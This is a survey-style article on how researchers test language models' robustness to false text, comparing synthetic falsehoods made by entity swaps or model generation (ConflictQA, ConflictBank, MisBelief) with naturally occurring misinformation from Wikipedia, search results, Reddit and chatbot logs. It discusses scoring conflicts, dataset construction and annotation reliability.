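# Natural misinformation and synthetic falsehoods as tests of language model robustness

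## What is tested when a model reads false text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions partly from what they learned in training and partly from text they are given, such as a web page, a patient's file or a post that the user pasted in. Some of that text is false. To test how models respond to it, researchers show them falsehoods and score the answers. Researchers can collect falsehoods that people wrote for other purposes, called natural misinformation, or create falsehoods for the test, called synthetic falsehoods. They create synthetic falsehoods by applying rules, using a language model or hiring writers. Synthetic falsehoods are cheaper and easier to control, and many published results depend on them.

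One of the best-known synthetic falsehoods concerns the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" The original passage describes large gates in the clouds, guarded by Saint Peter, keeper of the keys to the kingdom. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a program to replace his name with that of Mary Quant, a twentieth-century British fashion designer, sampled from the answers to other questions in the same dataset. The program left the details about the clouds and the keys unchanged. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) later reprinted the passage in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* as an example of an unrealistic test.

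The claim that rectal garlic boosts the immune system comes from Reddit, where people post health advice. Mount Sinai's February 2026 press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, describes a study that tested a range of language models on common health myths from Reddit. Medical Brief, a medical news site, reports that at least three of the models accepted the garlic claim.

A model that resists the false claim about Mary Quant may not resist the one about garlic. Probably nobody had claimed that Mary Quant guards heaven before a program generated the claim, so a model would have had no chance to learn a rebuttal. A health myth may have circulated for years, along with its debunkings, in the text on which models train. The two claims also differ in plausibility, meaning how likely a statement seems before anyone checks it. Longpre and colleagues also wanted the model to answer "Mary Quant", so resisting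 the false text was not the goal of their test.

### Context, memory and conflict

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output. Researchers call what the model learns this way its parametric memory, and the model relies on it when given only a question. The context is the text that accompanies the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents that look relevant and adds them to the context, so that the model can answer questions about things it never learned or learned wrongly. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, note that ChatGPT did this with Bing and Gemini with Google Search. They presume that erroneous or satirical pages caused Google's AI summaries to recommend glue on pizza.

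A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and the model's parametric memory. Kortukov and colleagues write $f(q)$ for the model's answer to a question $q$ alone and $f(q,c)$ for its answer when it also has the context $c$. If $f(q) \neq f(q,c)$, a knowledge update has taken place. These definitions don't specify which side is right. In one of their examples, the model answers from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the context is a real biographical passage with the correct disease, cholera, so the conflict involves no false text. Models kept their wrong answers in such cases much less often than the experiments with swapped names had suggested. A test of false text covers other conflicts, in which the context is wrong and the model's memory is usually right.

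False text also differs in its author's intent. An honest error is a false statement that its author believes. Disinformation is false or misleading text written to deceive. "Misinformation" sometimes means only honest errors, but the broader sense, which includes disinformation, suits testing better because a model receives the text without the author's motive.

A writer's motive still affects how a falsehood appears in the text. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 questions in which patients assumed something false or unsafe. They come from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the people who posted, a fitness ring showed a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute, and the question was whether the wearer should ask a doctor for a chest workup. A physician replied that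 the reading could hardly be accurate, since the wearer would be unresponsive. Nobody in such an exchange is trying to fool anyone, and the false assumption is embedded in a personal story. On 100 of these questions, GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88 cases, yet in 73 it also gave the help that the patient had requested based on the assumption. A test that checked only for corrections would have missed most of the cases in which it gave that help.

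Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Worse than Zero-shot?* that misleading posts in Reddit discussions of politicians' claims rarely contain an outright falsehood and instead mislead by framing, omission and slant. The Mary Quant passage has none of these features. It flatly contradicts one fact, which no writer would have had a reason to do.

### What each family of benchmark requires

The benchmarks fall into three rough families. A knowledge-conflict benchmark pairs a question with a passage that contradicts the model's usual answer, and the experimenter records which answer the model gives. This often takes two runs, one without the passage to establish the usual answer and one with it.

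A misinformation benchmark gives a model a false claim or passage and asks it either to judge whether the text is true or to answer a question without being misled by it. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests both with a benchmark called MISBENCH. In one task the model decides whether a passage is misinformation, and in another it answers a multiple-choice question after reading the passage.

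In fact-checking benchmarks, a model receives a claim with some evidence and has to decide whether the claim is true, as Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) define the task in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The claim, the evidence or both can be false. A model that follows the evidence does well when only the claim is false, but badly when the evidence is misleading. Zeng and colleagues built their benchmark, RAGuard, around this harder case. It has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit as possible evidence. Benchmark designers disagree about the right response to mixed evidence. AVeriTeC, an earlier dataset, has the model withhold a definite verdict, whereas RAGuard requires one.

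These names are a poor guide to content. Peng and colleagues made their misinformation by taking facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replacing one item in each with another of the same type. This is entity substitution, the operation that produced the Mary Quant example. A language model then wrote passages supporting the altered facts. Although its title calls it a misinformation benchmark, it is constructed as a knowledge-conflict benchmark, and Peng and colleagues list several knowledge-conflict datasets as related.

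### Two opposite meanings of "robust"

Longpre and colleagues were worried about models that recite instead of reading. A model that answers "Saint Peter" with the altered passage in front of it has ignored its source, and a model that ignores its source will also go on giving last year's answer when the facts have changed. Mary Quant is a stand-in for news. The falsity of the passage is almost beside the point, except that it lets the experimenter tell reading from remembering. They measured the fault with a score called the memorization ratio. Let $p_o$ be the share of altered passages on which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute. The score is then

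$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

They computed it only on questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap. Suppose a model gives the original answer on 20 passages out of 100, the substitute on 60 and something else on the remaining 20. Its ratio is 20/80, or 0.25, and for Longpre and colleagues lower would be better.

Peng and colleagues use the same ratio but treat a high value as good, because in their experiments a model that sticks to its memory has resisted misinformation. The ratio of 0.25, which earlier looked like a modest fault, here means that the model resists misinformation poorly.

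Throughout the literature, in older and newer work alike, papers differ on whether a model should resist false text or follow it. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the answer in a real retrieved passage with a wrong one and treats the result as noise that a good model should withstand. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 examples built by the same kind of swap, most of them for training, but treats the wrong answer as the one to learn. In one passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to "Kiyomori" instead of Saint Bernadette, and the dataset records "Kiyomori" as the faithful answer.

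*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) uses long passages, written by a language model, that support statements contradicting school science, such as that wood is magnetic. When asked why a tree branch floats on water, a model scores by choosing "Wood is magnetic". The scoring is fair as a test of whether a model follows a source, because the instructions tell it to use only the information in the context. But *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval, so a model's result on part of a safety suite improves when it says that wood is magnetic.

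A system that answers from a company's current price list should follow the list over its memory, but a health chatbot reading the open web should not follow whatever it finds. A score for following context can't replace a score for resisting false text, because the two can move in opposite directions. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that improving a model's factuality can make it less faithful to context.

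In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) held the underlying facts constant and changed the task. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory and ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. The model therefore discounted implausible passages fairly well. This tendency hurt its performance when it had to answer from the passage alone, where accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one.

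Wu and colleagues observe that a model can do well on a test of resistance to false context by ignoring all context. Such a model would also reject true corrections. Their benchmark therefore includes cases in which the document is right and the model is wrong, and it counts two errors separately: context bias, when the model gives up a correct answer for a false document, and prior bias, when it keeps a wrong answer despite a true document. A resistance score reported without a measure of prior bias is weak evidence of good judgement.

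### From swapped names to posts found in the wild

"Natural" and "synthetic" are the ends of a range, and rule-based swaps belong at the synthetic end. The program that made the Kiyomori passage also changed the actor David Soul's birthplace to "Amritsar, Illinois". It ran for about five and a half hours on an ordinary computer, without anyone writing a sentence.

Passages that a language model writes from scratch are smoother than those made by crude swaps. Kortukov and colleagues reprint one from earlier work by other researchers. It calls Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites an official government website and mentions the royal palace. Researchers wanted smooth passages because a model might learn to spot a crude swap by its clumsiness. *Why So Gullible?* (2023) introduced a set of model-written falsehoods for this reason, but concedes that they "can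 still be deemed synthetic".

People also write falsehoods specifically for tests, so the wording is human but serves the experimenter's purpose. Test designers can pay people to edit true passages, or they can enlist experts. The Mount Sinai study, for example, included 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and validated.

A real document into which a test designer has inserted a falsehood is closer to natural misinformation than a wholly synthetic text is. The Mount Sinai researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and added one fabricated recommendation to each. One recommendation told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. Models accepted errors in the discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears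 legitimate* (2026). If that holds up, a model's performance on forum myths is a poor predictor of its performance on false hospital documents. The most natural tests use existing online posts, such as the Reddit discussions in RAGuard.

The ordering is useful but a little too simple. The Mary Quant passage is strictly an altered document too, since everything in it except the name is real. It feels more artificial than the discharge note because a program picked the falsehood at random, while a careless person might have written the advice about cold milk. It therefore helps to consider provenance (who or what produced a text, and why) separately for the claim, the words around it and the route by which it reached the model. The Reddit myths in the Mount Sinai study, for example, are natural as claims, but the researchers worded each case in several ways, from neutral to emotionally charged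 or leading.

RAGuard uses natural claims and natural posts, but the posts are sorted by their effect on a model. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 each post with the claim it concerned and labelled the post misleading if GPT-4 then reached the wrong verdict. This rule labels 1,812 of the 16,331 documents (about 11 percent) as misleading, and it would include an entirely accurate post if GPT-4 drew the wrong conclusion from it. The labels reflect more than GPT-4's quirks, since repeating the labelling on a subset with two other models produced substantial agreement with one and moderate agreement with the other. But because the posts labelled misleading had already led GPT-4 to a wrong verdict, a model's accuracy on them will look worse than its accuracy on Reddit at large.

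To build their dataset, DRUID, Hagström and colleagues took claims that fact-checkers had already assessed, searched for them on Google and Bing, and kept the passages that a program ranked highest, regardless of what they contained. Human annotators found that half of the retrieved material took no clear position on the claim or did not contain enough information to settle it. Synthetic datasets, by contrast, almost always supply a passage that answers the question, correctly or incorrectly.

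## Making synthetic falsehoods

The method used to make a false passage can change a test's result. In 2021, researchers who swapped names in real passages concluded that models often ignore what they read. In 2023, another team had a language model write the false passages and concluded that models readily accept them. Newer models explain only part of the difference, because the 2023 team also tested its own models on passages with swapped names and got similar results to the 2021 study.

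### Swapping names

Longpre and colleagues used named-entity recognition software to select only questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. Their program then replaced each answer wherever it occurred in the accompanying passage.

Mary Quant came from the same dataset, but substitutes can also be drawn by popularity, measured in monthly Wikipedia page views. The altered passage might then place John Wayne at the gates of heaven. A type swap replaces the name with a different kind of thing, such as the United Nations. An alias swap changes only the form of the name, for example to Simon Peter, so the passage stays true and serves as a control. In the 2021 experiments, the model gave neither form of the name after at least 15 percent of alias swaps, on questions it had previously got right. Strict answer matching explains part of that, but falsehood does not cause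 all of the changed answers in a swap test.

Entity substitution changes one name in a passage and leaves everything else the same, which takes almost no effort. However, the surrounding text can conflict with the new name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan on 6 April 1917, a date that still points to Germany. The software's categories are also coarse, so in one passage "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and in another the Jordan becomes "the His Airness River". Human graders read 80 to 100 examples of each kind. When the new name came from the same dataset, they judged it grammatical in 84 percent of passages, compared with 98 percent for the originals, and identified the intended answer in 82 percent, compared with 91 percent.

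The researchers fine-tuned T5, a Google model, on question-answering data with one retrieved passage per question. After training on Natural Questions, a standard question set, the model still gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time when the passage had been altered. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, that figure reached 75 percent. The memorization ratio also grew with model size, from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion. Longpre and colleagues concluded that such models were unlikely to rely on retrieved text over memory.

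That conclusion always applied less broadly than its reputation suggests. For the model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5 percent on its own training questions but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers did not occur in the training set. Much of the apparent reliance on memory was repetition of answers from that extra training. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) found ratios below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for a model trained to read several passages at once.

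### Editing a single fact

CounterFact does not use a passage. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to test model editing, which changes a model's parameters so that it states a new fact. The dataset uses false facts because a model is unlikely to have learned them already, so any success can be attributed to the edit.

Each of the 21,919 records starts from a triple of subject, relation and object. The false object comes from other triples with the same relation. In one record, for example, Pierre Curie's area of work becomes medicine. Each record also contains two paraphrases of the statement and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose facts an edit should not change. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location, the model should still answer that the Louvre is in Paris.

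These records let a test designer control wording tightly and measure side effects directly. They take little work to produce once someone has written templates for each relation. They do not show how a model handles a document unless the designer writes one around each statement. Their plausibility also varies a good deal. Medicine is a believable field for Curie, but *AKEW* (2024), a benchmark for model editing, reprints a record in which Iveco, a truck maker, produces the iPhone 5.

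Some CounterFact falsehoods don't work in a test of conflict between context and memory, because the model already considers them more likely than the truth. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, rated the false object as more probable than the true one in 22.2 percent of cases, and GPT-J, a larger open model, did so in 16.3 percent. In those cases, accepting the false statement doesn't show whether the context influenced the model.

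### Passages written against the model's own answer

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that models had resisted passages in which one name was swapped for another because the swap made the passages incoherent. In their example, London is the capital of the USA and the Washington Monument is one of London's landmarks. ChatGPT, given this passage and asked for the capital of the USA, answered "Washington D.C."

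Their alternative starts by having the model under test answer a question without any passage and explain the background to its answer. When asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the model named Demis Hassabis, who is the chief executive. The researchers use a rule to replace that answer with another of the same type, in this case Jeff Dean, and ChatGPT writes a passage supporting the new answer. A classifier then checks that each passage supports its answer. Finally, the researchers give the model its own background text as evidence and discard the question if the model changes its answer, because such an unstable answer is poor evidence of what the model has memorised. The usual name for the resulting dataset is ConflictQA.

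On the same questions, ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to keep their remembered answers when they read swapped passages and to abandon them when they read generated ones. On PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, the memorization ratio was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4 when they read two generated passages that both contradicted the remembered answer. These figures, like those for T5, are now out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the models and questions stayed the same while the method of making the passages changed.

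Coherence alone may not explain the difference, because generated passages also include support for their claims. The Néma passage from this dataset, for example, cites an official website, which a name swap would not add. Such support seems to matter. When ChatGPT was given one passage on each side, it chose the contradicting answer 56.7 percent of the time, but only 18.8 percent once the researchers had cut the contradicting passage down to a bare answer.

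Many of the contradicting passages are true, so a low ratio here also doesn't measure gullibility. When the model's own answer was wrong, Xie and colleagues built the passage from the correct fact. For instance, ChatGPT credited the film *The Cardinal* to the wrong producer, and the passage named the actual producer, Otto Preminger. Before filtering, ChatGPT answered 44.4 percent of the PopQA questions wrong and 44.6 percent right, so a large share of the switches may have been corrections. The low ratios support the claim that these models followed coherent passages, but finding how often they followed false ones requires a separate count.

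The method takes more work than swapping and eliminates many questions. Of 14,267 PopQA questions, about 7,900 remained for ChatGPT. The remaining questions differ between models because they depend on each model's answers, and their number ranges from 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, an open model, to 9,544 for GPT-4. Differences between two models' results therefore partly reflect differences in the questions.

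### Seven million pairs

In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined swapping with generation on a far larger scale. They took 2,863,205 facts from Wikidata, limited to the hundred most frequent relations, and replaced the object in each with another of the same type. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote a supporting passage for each claim in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. Generating the passages took 120 hours on 16 graphics processors. The result was 7,453,853 pairs of claims and supporting passages.

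Of these more than seven million pairs, only 1,878,340 are plain misinformation, such as a news report that the actress Anne Hathaway has won the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, for her first novel. Another 1,991,218 are the original, unaltered claims. In a further 1,650,026, the altered claim is dated to the future, in this example to April 2033. In the remaining 1,934,269, the claim is about an invented namesake, here an American writer also called Anne Hathaway.

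Su and colleagues found that models kept their remembered answer least often in the namesake cases, and took this as a sign that subtle conflicts confuse models more than explicit errors do. A simpler reading is that the question was ambiguous and the passage settled which person it meant. A model that answers "Hugo Award" after reading about the writer has accepted nothing false about the actress. Similarly, no one can yet say that a claim about 2033 is false. This reading fits one of their own experiments, in which they gave Llama 3 70B one passage on each side and added the year or a description of the person to the question. The model's average memorization ratio fell from 67.5 percent to 8.3 percent.

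Even in the plain misinformation, the new object may not contradict the old one, because a person can win several awards, attend several universities and work for several employers. Volunteers who read 200 examples found one such case, an academic whose generated passage mentioned both his real employer and the false one. But they were checking whether the passages supported their claims and contradicted each other, and neither check establishes that the altered claim is false.

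Automatic filters first deleted passages in which Llama had apologised or refused instead of writing, which made up about 9 percent of the misinformation group. The model presumably refused the nastier claims more often, and if so, the set is short of falsehoods that resemble malicious rumours. Only 553,117 of the original facts, or 19 percent, passed every filter in all four versions and became test questions.

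The scale let Su and colleagues continue training a model on more than a billion tokens (word fragments) of true and false passages. When one third of the material was false, the share of original answers from Mistral-7B, another open model, fell by 37.6 percent. Scale matters much less for testing a finished model, because 2,000 independent items already estimate a percentage to within about two points. Millions of pairs made by one method also share that method's limits. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) criticises ConflictBank for reducing conflicts to "binary factual mismatches".

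### Revising the evidence until it looks credible

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) introduces the newest of these methods, which generates false claims with supporting evidence instead of swapping a single fact. Its benchmark, MisBelief, starts from 1,600 genuine news articles in eight fields, including health, politics and sport. GPT-4.1 writes three false claims from each article, 4,800 in total: an overt falsehood, a mixture of truth and invention, and a subtle distortion. The model then drafts short pieces of supporting evidence and improves them over several rounds of criticism and rewriting. With three pieces per claim and five rounds, the revisions alone take roughly 144,000 model calls.

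The model under test rates each claim from 1, strong disbelief, to 5, strong belief. Refined evidence raised the ratings by an average of 93.0 percent across seven models, counting one twice because it ran with and without explicit reasoning. GPT-5 rated the subtle distortions 1.94 without evidence, 1.72 with first drafts of the evidence, and 3.91 after three rounds of revision. Testing only the first drafts would have suggested that GPT-5 resists fabricated evidence.

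The 93 percent figure is hard to interpret because a percentage increase depends on where the scale starts. GPT-5's rating of overt falsehoods rose 140 percent, from 1.19 to 2.86, but stayed below the midpoint of the scale. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the same change would be from 0.19 to 1.86, an almost tenfold rise. The share of claims that GPT-5 rated 3 or lower is easier to interpret, and it also shows a large effect. It fell from 95.3 to 25.6 percent for subtle distortions and from 99.6 to 63.0 percent for overt falsehoods.

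The cause of the increase is less clear, because revision changed length, detail, register and appeals to authority all at once. Three rounds of revision lengthened the average piece from 22.7 words to 50.6. The share containing a date or time rose from 3.8 percent to 43.8 percent, and the share naming one of five major news organisations rose from 0.8 percent to 26.5 percent. In one case, the first draft was a casual remark that an eclipse would knock out phones, and the third revision cited astronomers interviewed on Chile's national broadcaster. The models were also told to rate each claim in light of the evidence supplied, so some of the increase may simply reflect the models following instructions.

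Wan and colleagues then generated evidence in the same way for 250 claims that people had really spread, drawn from 16 existing datasets. After five rounds, ratings from four models had risen by an average of 87.3 percent. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on invented claims, but weaker evidence about how models respond to natural misinformation, because the supporting evidence was still generated. The sample also excluded any claim that GPT-4.1 had failed to recognise as false, which probably removed many claims that mislead models without added evidence. GPT-5's ratings rose somewhat less on the real claims (from 1.65 to 3.14) than on the synthetic ones (from 1.61 to 3.53, averaged across the three levels).

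Higher ratings often did not change the model's advice. The researchers took 800 cases in which the evidence had turned GPT-5's verdict from right to wrong and asked the model for practical advice related to each. The advice changed in 29 percent of cases.

### Checks on generated items

A classifier can automatically test every item to see whether the false passage supports its claim and whether it conflicts with a true passage on the same point. On samples of 200, the classifier that Xie and colleagues used for support was right 99 percent of the time, and the one that Su and colleagues trained for conflict was right more than 95 percent of the time. Neither check would catch the Washington Monument example, because that passage does support the claim that London is the capital. The builder has to list the other facts in the passage that depend on the original answer and change or remove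 them. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024), which tests model editing with made-up facts, discards items in which a swap could make the altered facts contradict one another.

A passage must also contradict the answer that the model under test gives without it. This means first asking the model every question without the passage, preferably in more than one wording, and separately analysing the items it gets wrong. The CounterFact figures for unedited models show how many items this can affect.

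To rate fluency, graders should read altered and original passages mixed together, without knowing which is which. The originals supply the baseline, so a score of 82 percent for finding the right answer should be compared with the 91 percent that untouched passages scored. Fluent passages can still be implausible. In the 2021 grading, popularity swaps, which can produce claims such as John Wayne standing at the gates of heaven, scored 98 percent for fluency, the same as the originals. Plausibility therefore needs its own rating, and experiments that vary it alone are described later, under test design. Builders should also report length, dates and named sources for each version, as Wan and colleagues did, so that readers can see what else changed.

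The check that builders most often skip is whether the substitute answer is actually false. It has to be compared with every correct answer, not only the one it replaces. Xie and colleagues filtered out exact matches with known correct answers, but exact matching misses a second name for the same person. *Propagation and Pitfalls* keeps an item only if the made-up answer is invalid for the question. Where a relation allows several values, the question needs rewording so that only one answer is right, for instance by asking who won a given prize in a given year. When a claim is distorted from a news story, someone has to compare it with the story. Wan and colleagues had two experts rate the credibility of 200 pieces of evidence, of which they found 89.5 percent credible, but the paper reports no such check that the claims are false. The subtle distortions most need this check because they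 stay closest to the source article.

Every item should also carry a date. *AKEW* includes real updates alongside its false ones, and its sample entry lists Rishi Sunak as the current British prime minister, but he left office in July 2024. Items that turn out to be true can still be included in the cases that test for prior bias, with their scoring reversed.

Filters don't replace reading the items, and the sample size limits what readers can conclude. The check of ConflictBank found one faulty item in 200, which is compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 2.8 percent, or some 15,000 of the dataset's 553,117 questions. If readers find no faults in $n$ randomly chosen items, the 95 percent upper limit on the fault rate is roughly $3/n$, so a builder needs about 300 clean items to claim a rate under 1 percent.

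Some faulty items are found only after the test has run. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a contradicting passage, and traced 34 of them to faults in the items, mostly ambiguous passages or questions that could be answered from common sense or their own wording. Test builders should also read an equal number of cases in which the model accepted the passage's claim, because faulty items there make the model look easier to mislead than it is.

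## Collecting falsehoods that people wrote

Natural misinformation is slow to gather because someone has to find each false text and then confirm that it is false. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) spent more than 180 hours reading people's conversations with chatbots for *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* and found 309 usable questions, about one every 35 minutes.

### Errors in reference works and search results

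Wikipedia's volunteer editors attach warning tags to passages that contradict each other. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected about 1,200 articles with such tags. They checked 261 tags against the articles, the editors' comments and, when necessary, the edit history, and upheld 130. They extracted pairs of conflicting passages from these, edited them lightly so that each made sense alone, and wrote questions whose answers depend on which passage the reader uses. The work took about half an hour per tag and produced 253 test items. In one item, the passages disagree about whether two or three monks know the secret recipe of Chartreuse, a French liqueur. In 36 percent of items, the conflict is implicit. For example, a reader has to subtract 1,195 deaths from 1,959 people aboard the *Lusitania* to notice that the passages disagree about the number of survivors.

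Hou and colleagues tested five models, the newest from 2024, on 48 of these items. When shown only one of the passages, the models gave that passage's answer in 83 to 98 percent of cases. When shown both, they usually gave one answer without mentioning the other, and reported both without favouring either in only 2 to 10 percent of cases. Telling the models to consider conflicting information raised that share from 10.4 to 43.8 percent for Llama 3 70B, but only from 6.3 to 10.4 percent for GPT-4.

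GPT-4 did much better when simply told to look for contradictions, and explained them reasonably in about 88 percent of cases. But after the researchers edited the contradictions out, it confirmed only 44 percent of the pairs as consistent and made up conflicts in the rest, which a test with only contradictory pairs would not have shown.

Search results also disagree with one another. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Liu, Ning and colleagues ran Google searches on questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read up to ten result snippets per question, noted every answer the snippets supported and chose one as correct. About 25 percent of the 1,510 questions drew conflicting answers. For example, the results for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album suggested 2003,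 2011 and the end of the 2010s. In their dataset, QACC, any two different answers count as a conflict, even if they don't logically contradict each other.

All three models tested did worse on questions with conflicting results. GPT-4o mini matched the chosen answer exactly on 42.5 percent of them and 54.1 percent of the others. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 35.8 and 53.1 percent, and Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft, scored 42.5 and 52.0 percent. The conflicts may explain only part of these gaps, because the two groups contain different questions. Nearly 40 percent of "how" questions had conflicting results, compared with about 20 percent of "who" questions, and "how" questions are probably harder even without conflicts.

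Liu and colleagues also tried a method from *Why So Gullible?* that trains a model to identify altered passages and ignore them. Phi-3 scored 46.3 percent after this training, compared with 49.6 percent after ordinary training on the same questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method suits passages in which someone has replaced a few names, and that natural conflicts are too different. But Phi-3 also did worse with this training on passages with swapped names, so their explanation is doubtful.

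### Propaganda and popular myths

Wikipedia's errors and Google's conflicting snippets may not have misled many people. Other datasets start from falsehoods that governments have promoted or that the public has believed. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) compiled HistoricalMisinfo, which covers 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions. Each event has a factual summary and a revisionist one, which gives an account that a government or movement has distorted for its own ends. In 1957, for instance, a waste tank exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and spread radiation across the Urals. The revisionist summary records that officials kept silent or called it a small industrial accident.

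The researchers wrote the summaries from scholarly and archival sources. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, then turned each event into 11 requests, such as one for a museum label, a textbook passage or a social media post. The requests therefore put a natural revisionist story into synthetic wording.

The neutral requests contain no false text, so they test what a model writes from memory. Three language models judged whether each response was closer to the factual summary. By majority vote, the share of responses that were not closer to it ranged from 10.6 percent for Grok 3 mini to 31.6 percent for Mistral 7B. Few of these responses endorsed the revisionist account outright. Most softened or omitted the central facts, or treated both accounts as equally valid. Some failures were unrelated to revisionism. For example, one model invented a dam breach when asked for a museum label about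 a 1957 Soviet industrial accident.

When the requests explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the rate rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 percent. This measures how often a model writes propaganda on request, which is weak evidence about whether it would believe the same account in a document.

ECHOMIST, a benchmark built by Guo and colleagues, is closer to everyday use. In one of its questions, a user asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid the radiation, taking the danger for granted. The researchers looked for such questions in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They estimated that only about 1 in 500 conversations in one collection, WildChat, was relevant. GPT-4 could not pick these out reliably, so the researchers searched with more than 200 keywords and read over 26,000 conversations themselves.

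They also started from more than 1,000 articles by Snopes, a fact-checking site, traced false claims back to the original posts, and collected 222 messages there from people who had engaged with the claims and passed them on. GPT-4 then wrote 2,160 more queries about the same 216 claims, so four fifths of the benchmark has synthetic wording.

OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, reinforced the false assumption in 25.8 percent of its responses. GPT-4 did so in 37.3 percent and Llama 3.1 70B in 57 percent. Ignorance was not the main cause of Llama's errors, since it answered 81.8 percent of questions correctly when asked directly whether claims like these were true. On claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after the models' training had ended, most models reinforced the falsehood in more than 70 percent of cases. These models are now old, but the difference between older and newer claims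 matters for any test of this kind.

### Who decides what is true

WikiContradict avoids this question because a model scores by reporting both answers. Reporting both is sensible when two passages from the same encyclopedia disagree, but it does not show whether a model can resist the wrong answer.

In QACC, a single worker decided which answer to each question was correct. The reason workers gave most often was that most of the snippets supported the answer they chose. If most websites have copied the same mistake, that mistake can become the reference answer, and a model that doesn't repeat it is marked wrong.

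HistoricalMisinfo depends on its compilers' reading of the sources, and no professional historian took part. For ECHOMIST, Guo and colleagues relied on Snopes to check the claims from social media and checked the rest themselves. They also classify a claim as inaccurate if credible sources consider it debatable. A model that only questions such a claim gets 3 points out of 5, although questioning it may be the best answer available.

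Professional fact-checkers' verdicts can also be contested or go out of date. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, cite research that found 11 percent of PolitiFact's verified claims uncheckable. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, note that Facebook removed posts in April 2020 claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook allowed such posts again in May 2021, as the lab-leak hypothesis began to attract serious attention.

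Researchers often report disagreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e},$$

where $a$ is the share of items on which two people agree and $e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. One of the QACC researchers relabelled 50 questions, and the kappa with the workers on whether a conflict existed was 0.615. If both sides marked about a quarter of the questions as conflicts, $e$ is $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$ and $a$ is about 0.86, so they disagreed on about seven questions. They also chose different correct answers for 12 percent of the questions. With that much room for dispute, a gap of two points between models means little.

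The main agreement figures for the other three benchmarks instead measure how consistently people scored the models' responses. Two people can agree perfectly that a response matches the reference answer even if that answer is wrong. For HistoricalMisinfo, five people rated 30 responses and agreed only moderately.

The number of items dropped after a second reading is better evidence of the items' quality. Hou and colleagues dropped 7 of the 55 items in their scored sample because the contradictions turned out to be unclear. If nobody reread the 205 items outside that sample as closely, about 25 of them may have the same fault.

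### Why honest errors are scarce

Fact-checkers have limited time, so they choose claims that are prominent and potentially harmful. Glockner and colleagues examined 20,274 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2021, and found that fewer than 10 percent of those from 2021 were correct. ECHOMIST similarly includes only claims that are inaccurate, widely circulated and harmful. Guo and colleagues distinguish it from earlier collections of innocent misconceptions, such as the assumption in one Reddit question that power plants store electric current.

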